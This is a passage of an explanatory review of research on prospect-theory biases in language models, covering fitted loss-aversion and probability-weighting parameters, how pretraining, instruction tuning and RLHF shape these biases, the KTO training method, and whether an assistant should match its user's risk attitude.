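| ChatGPT-4 Turbo | 1.48 | 1.18 | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.32 | 0.76 | 15.2% |
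| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.33 | 0.88 | 12.5% |
| Human sample | 3.47 | 0.69 | 16.9% |

Claude's high average λ, 6.32, depends heavily on how the method scores the highest answer to the mixed list. The prompt allowed only six answers to that list. At Claude's usual curvature, the highest one fits any λ between about 4.8 and 13.5, and the method records the midpoint, 9.16.

The values also changed when the prompt described a person by details such as age, sex and education and asked the model to consider how that person would decide. Claude's λ fell to 2.60 when these details were chosen at random and to 2.17 when they matched real populations. ChatGPT's a fell from 1.18 to 0.85 while Gemini's rose from 0.88 to 1.2, so ChatGPT switched to overweighting small probabilities and Gemini to underweighting them.

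### Probability weighting

There is less evidence on probability weighting than on loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg provide none, because all their gambles were 50:50 and their formulas had no weighting parameter. The other main estimates come from *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). They used the same three lists with larger amounts, but asked about each of the 35 pairs separately, 256 times per model. They used the 1992 weighting formula, so their γ can be compared with the human value of 0.61.

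| Model | λ | γ | Weight of a 10% chance | Adequate fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.75 | 15.6% | No |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 19.1% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.03% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 0.90 | 12.2% | No |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 0.87 | 12.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.81 | 14.1% | Yes |

Five models overweighted a 10% chance, mostly by less than people do, and the other two gave it almost no weight. Wang and colleagues counted a fit as adequate if the predicted choice shares were off by no more than 20 percentage points on average and the theory clearly beat random guessing. Meeting that standard doesn't guarantee a sensible λ, since two of the five models that met it have a λ of 0.01 or 4.00, the limits of the range the researchers searched. The researchers' choice formula also leaves out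 μ, so differences in how consistently the models choose can affect the estimates of λ and γ.

Neither set of lists includes a chance below 10%. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller one with the 1979 lottery and insurance pair, which involves a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning or losing $5,000. GPT-3 had gone against the human pattern on this pair. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B never gave the human combination of answers in 100 attempts each. Jia and colleagues' table shows Claude 3 Opus inflating small probabilities (*a* = 0.76), but this did not carry over to the 1979 pair, a famous example of the effect.

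### Larger models and warnings against bias

The lottery pair was one of 16 questions that Bini and colleagues asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Six questions were about preferences, three of them from prospect theory, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The researchers called an answer human-like if it departed from the rational answer in the way people's answers typically do.

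On the preference questions, newer models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors. Larger models gave rational answers 33 points less often than smaller ones of the same generation. They also gave human-like answers 22 points more often, but this difference was not statistically significant. On the belief questions, newer and larger models were more rational.

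Despite the overall trend, results differed widely between biases. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the human pair of answers to the $1,000 and $2,000 framing problem, while Llama 3 70B never did. GPT-3 had shown only half of the pattern on this problem. On the loss-aversion question, Gemini gave human-like answers 88% of the time and Claude 66%, but GPT-4 and Llama never did. The finding that larger models are more like people therefore doesn't hold for loss aversion in general. It also predates most of the models in Marks and Vollberg's experiment, several of which follow expected value closely.

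Bini and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. Adding one sentence that told the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility raised rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 points. On the three prospect-theory questions, they also added a summary of the theory and a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes. Compared with the one sentence alone, this cut rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20, though the evidence for the rise is weak.

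The researchers suggest that too much information gets in the way. The summary may also have made the typical human answers more likely by describing them. GPT-4o wrote the summary, which contains at least one error. It attributes buying insurance to the underweighting of large probabilities instead of the overweighting of small ones.

### What a fitted parameter means

If λ were a stable trait of a model, it should stay the same when "30%" is replaced with an equivalent phrase. Wang and colleagues offered each model a choice between a chance of $100 stated as a percentage and one described in words such as "likely" or "very unlikely". They took a phrase's equivalent for each model to be the percentage at which the model chose the two options equally often. They then substituted phrases for percentages in the gambles originally given to five open models, in four rounds that differed in which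 options used phrases.

Mistral's λ went from 0.57 with numbers to 0.01, 0.01, 2.26 and 0.27 in the next four rounds. In the first of these four, only the gambles without losses had changed, and the mixed gambles still had their numbers. The fall to 0.01 in that round therefore can't be a response to losses described in words. It may come from fitting all three parameters together, or from the earlier answers included in each prompt.

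Some of the phrases were also far from equivalent to the numbers they replaced. For Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" replaced a 10% chance, although the model had treated the phrase as about 46%. Rescaling each pair of phrases to add up to 100% still left it at 32%. Qwen2.5 14B is a fairer test because its phrases were within three percentage points of the original numbers. When words replaced the numbers in both options, its λ rose from 1.91 to 2.53 and its γ rose from 0.90 to 1.74, a change from mild overweighting of small chances to strong underweighting. However, prospect theory had described this model's choices poorly even with numbers.

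Wang and colleagues conclude that a fitted parameter is not necessarily a stable measure of a model's attitude to risk. The parameter summarises the model's choices in one format, and it is useful beyond that format only if it also predicts choices elsewhere. GPT-5 nano came close to this standard in Marks and Vollberg's gambles. Its λ, fitted to all its choices, stayed between 1.005 and 1.04 whether the questions came separately, with its earlier answers included, or in one list. Kimi K2.5's λ rose from 1.07 to 1.28 across the same formats.

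GPT-5 nano's λ is probably stable because the model calculates expected values, which would keep λ near 1 in any format. GPT-5 mini, a closely related model, had a λ at the upper limit of 4.00 in Wang and colleagues' test, where the instructions allowed reasoning but prohibited calculating expected values. The gambles also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prohibition.

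## Are the biases memorised or learned, and what does preference training add?

A language model could learn to answer like a person in at least three ways. Its training data could have included the published problems along with people's typical answers, as Binz and Schulz suspected of the puzzles they gave GPT-3. The model could have learned more general tendencies from that data, such as diminishing sensitivity to amounts. Or the tendencies could come from later training, when developers turn a base model into an assistant.

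These explanations predict different results. If a model is recalling problems it has seen, the bias should disappear when the amounts, odds and story are all new. If the model learned the bias as a habit from its training data, the bias should carry over to new problems and already appear in base models. If later training is the cause, base models should lack the bias, and models that share the same later training should have similar biases. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

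Recall alone does not explain the evidence well. Bini and colleagues tested four models on the 1979 lottery and insurance pair, and none ever gave the human answers, although the pair is famous. Chandramouli and Gernand found framing gaps of 27 to 79 points when models read no cards, and three of their four stories were new. If the stories counted equally, the outbreak story, the only old one, could supply at most 25 of those points, so some of the gap in every model came from the new stories. But the new stories copied the structure of the 1981 problem, which a model might recognise.

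### A model that has read only arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, ruled out recall by training a model on arithmetic and no prose. The model had about 10 million parameters and learned from a million equations such as 30\*0.79-261\*0.83=-192.93, the kind of calculation that an expected value requires.

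The numbers in the sums followed realistic frequencies. Probabilities near 0 and 1 were common and those near 0.5 were rare, as in English phrases about chance. Small amounts far outnumbered large ones, as in payments from UK bank accounts.

The network represents each input internally as a list of 320 numbers. Zhu and colleagues reduced these lists to a single dimension and plotted them against the original probabilities and amounts. The plots resembled the curves of prospect theory. The best-fitting γ was 0.58, close to the human 0.61. λ was 1.4, above 1 but well below the human 2.25. The value curves were much flatter than people's, with exponents of 0.42 and 0.45.

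A plausible reason is that the network learns to tell common numbers apart better than rare ones. It would then separate 1% from 2% more sharply than 50% from 51%, much as probability weighting does. Networks trained on evenly spread numbers showed weaker distortions, which fits this explanation.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how well the representations predict human choices in a large collection of gambles.

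| Basis of the prediction | Variance in human choices explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, realistic frequencies | 70.8% |
| Arithmetic model, even frequencies | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic model, realistic frequencies but corrupted answers | 61.4% |
| The same network before any training | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, internal representations | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 14.2% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
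| Expected value | 31.6% |

The predictions come from a regression fitted to the human choices, and the arithmetic model never chooses between gambles. The regression uses three of the 320-number lists for each problem, while prospect theory has only a few adjustable parameters. The two Llama rows show how much this step matters, since a regression on Llama's representations predicts people's choices well but Llama's own choices do not. The regression's flexibility can't explain the whole result, because it does badly with the untrained network.

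Realistic frequencies improved the prediction by only 1.5 points, so the main evidence for their importance is the shape of the curves. The curves show that something like prospect theory can emerge without training on text about human decisions. This does not establish that a chatbot's biases arise in the same way, because chatbots are also trained on such text and then go through further training.

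### Does tuning add the bias?

Developers usually tune a base model in two steps. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. In preference training, it learns from human judgments of which outputs are better. The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured the certainty effect before and after tuning. The score is the share of answers that pick an option when it is guaranteed, minus the share that pick its counterpart when both options are risky. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the strongest possible effect in the same direction as in humans.

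| Model family | Base model | Instruction tuning | Instruction tuning and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | not tested |
| T5 11B | 0.09 | 0.17 | not tested |

All three families moved in the human direction, although the change in T5 was not statistically significant. OpenAI did not publish every difference between its three models, so the rise in the first row may have other causes besides tuning.

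Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. Itzhak and colleagues scored base models by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, and tuned models by reading the text they produced. When they showed base Mistral a few unrelated choices before the test question, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model can get it either by calculating expected values correctly or by ignoring the content of the options. The amounts and odds stayed close to the 1979 ones, so the experiment doesn't exclude recall.

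Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the cause more directly by swapping instruction data between two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B. They tuned each model on its own instruction dataset and, separately, on the other's. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, then scored the results on 32 biases, including framing and loss aversion. Scores should be similar among models that share a dataset if instruction data creates the biases, or among models that share a base if the base model matters more.

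The silhouette score is near 1 when groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data, and 0.014 for random grouping. The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but even its groups overlapped heavily. The same ordering appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

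The certainty effect did not always grow with tuning. OLMo's score fell from 0.00 to −0.13 with its original tuning, while T5's rose from 0.09 to 0.17. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones.

The two base models differ in design as well as in training text, so the result can't show that the text is responsible. Itzhak and colleagues also tuned them by training only a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the base models' behaviour than full tuning would. Most importantly, they varied only instruction data, so their experiment provides little evidence about the largest jump in the earlier table, from 0.24 to 0.67, which came with RLHF.

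Base models clearly have some biases before any later training, and the tilt towards gains in Llama 3.1 405B's ratings is further evidence of this. Later training can still change how models choose a great deal, since training for mathematics seems to bring their choices closer to expected value.

### Tuning can make a model cautious

Preference training usually aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested whether training for these goals also affects risk-taking. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that had received little preference training, and tuned copies of it on question-and-answer pairs about each goal separately or all three together.

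They then asked each copy whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as an investor. They also asked how much of $10 it would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it.

| Tuned for | Calls itself risk-averse | Calls itself risk-neutral | Average stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15% | 4% | $6.98 |
| Harmlessness | 0% | 100% | $5.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1% | 99% | $4.98 |
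| Honesty | 33% | 66% | $4.62 |
| All three | 98% | 2% | $1.82 |

The extra caution in the last row may come from more training instead of from the combination of goals, because the combined dataset had about 180 pairs and the single-goal datasets only about 60 each. The tuning run was also very small compared with the preference training of a commercial chatbot.

Neither measure shows loss aversion, because ordinary risk aversion would also explain the small stakes.

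Ouyang and colleagues warn that heavily tuned models could cause severe underinvestment. The $10 question can't support this, because the bet is fair and betting less loses no money on average. A second, more relevant test gave the models historical returns for US shares and Treasury notes. With returns from outside recessions, the starting model put 54% into shares and the model tuned for all three goals put in 35%. With returns from recessions, they put in 43% and 4%. Telling the tuned model to be risk-loving did not remove the difference.

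### Raters may pass on their own biases

In standard RLHF, human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The formula treats a rater's choice as a true preference plus random noise. Random mistakes bring the two scores closer together, but a bias that most raters share raises the score of the option it favours relative to the other, and the formula cannot distinguish this from a true preference.

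Suppose raters compare advice to take a sure option with advice to gamble, and split in the same proportions as participants in the meta-analysis that Kühberger reports. Under gain wording, 63% would prefer the advice to take the sure option, so the reward model would learn to score it 0.53 higher than the advice to gamble. Under loss wording, only 41% would prefer it, so the reward model would learn to score it 0.36 lower. A chatbot trained to earn high scores would learn to change its advice with the wording.

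This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding. The rise in the certainty effect between OpenAI's last two GPT-3-family models is consistent with it, but any other change OpenAI made between them could also explain the rise. Most of what raters judge has nothing to do with gambles, so the effect of their ratings on these biases could be small. A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same pairs of answers, one with ratings from people who saw only one wording and the other with ratings from people who saw both.

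### Prospect theory as a training formula

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, put prospect theory into the training method itself. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, needs only a label that marks each output as good or bad, whereas most preference training needs pairs. The training process adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which here means a penalty:

- for a good output, loss = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)));
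- for a bad output, loss = λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))).

In this formula, r is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the output's probability under the model in training and its probability under the original model. It rises as training makes the output more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the outputs the model might produce, and KTO uses a rough estimate of this average. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is an S-shaped curve, and β controls how quickly it flattens.

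With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, a good output at the reference point has a loss of 0.50. Raising r by 10 cuts the loss to 0.27, and raising it by another 10 cuts it only to 0.12, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity. Examples far from the reference point therefore have little effect on training. This helps when some labels are wrong, but the model may also fail to learn from useful examples that are difficult.

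Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 with KTO and 40.0 with DPO. Removing the reference point from KTO lowered its score to 49.5.

The loss-aversion part of the theory did less well. By default λ_D and λ_U both equal 1, so good and bad outputs count equally. When the researchers made bad outputs count twice as much, which is close to the human λ of 2.25, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5. They generally recommend giving good examples as much total weight as bad ones, or up to 1.5 times as much. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad outputs matters more, they suggest giving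 bad examples more total weight.

Even a high λ_U would not make the finished model loss-averse about money, because the gains and losses in the formula are changes in the probability of a piece of text. If the good examples all recommend the option with the higher expected value, KTO trains the model to recommend it too, whatever the weights are.

KTO leaves out probability weighting, because people who judge an output don't see how likely the model was to produce it. A follow-up paper, *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), added a human-like distortion of probability to KTO, DPO and a third method, GRPO. Training normally works better when the model keeps generating new outputs to learn from than when it uses a fixed collection. With the distortion, training on a fixed collection matched the results of training on new outputs and ran up to six times faster. Here too, the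 distorted probabilities are those of the model's outputs, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat a 1% chance of winning a prize.

### Should an assistant copy its user's attitude to risk?

If training can change a model's attitude to risk, developers have to decide what that attitude should be. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) argue that a model should match the risk attitude of the person it advises, including their loss aversion. Itzhak and colleagues instead treat biases such as the certainty effect as flaws in a decision assistant.

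Liu, Yang and Tam asked two small models to choose on behalf of 400 invented people. The fitted λ hardly differed between men and women or between age groups. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer statements that suited each person, such as one about the thrill of risky bets for a risk-seeker. On new invented people, λ moved in the intended direction. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for those who seek risk in both gains and losses, and rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for those who avoid it in both. These λ values are hard to compare with human ones because the printed formula equates the subjective value of a gamble with a dollar amount.

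The labels are a bigger problem because the researchers had the models guess each person's attitude to risk from a short biography. Llama called 94.5% of the women risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. An assistant trained on such guesses could give a woman cautious advice because of her sex. Matching a real user would require evidence of that user's own choices.

Developers can also change risk-taking without retraining. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) recorded 3,000 choices that Gemma 2 9B made between gambles and identified a pattern of internal activity that correlated with its preferences. Adding this pattern while the model ran made it choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious.

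The pattern also affected answers that were not about gambles. Gemma described stealing a cable television connection as a relatively minor offence when the pattern was added and as unethical when it was subtracted. Adjusting a model to match a user's appetite for investment risk could therefore also change its advice on matters where the user wanted no change.

An assistant has the strongest reason to copy a user's attitude to risk when that attitude reflects the user's circumstances. Someone with few savings has good reason to take a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, and an assistant that recommended the gamble would be giving bad advice. Framing effects are the weakest case for copying. If a user switches options when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved, the assistant has no single attitude to copy.

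Loss aversion is harder to classify, because it may be a lasting dislike of losing or may depend on a reference point that shifts with the wording. An assistant could find out by asking the user to make the same choice described once as gains and once as losses, and follow the user's attitude to losses only if the answer stays the same.
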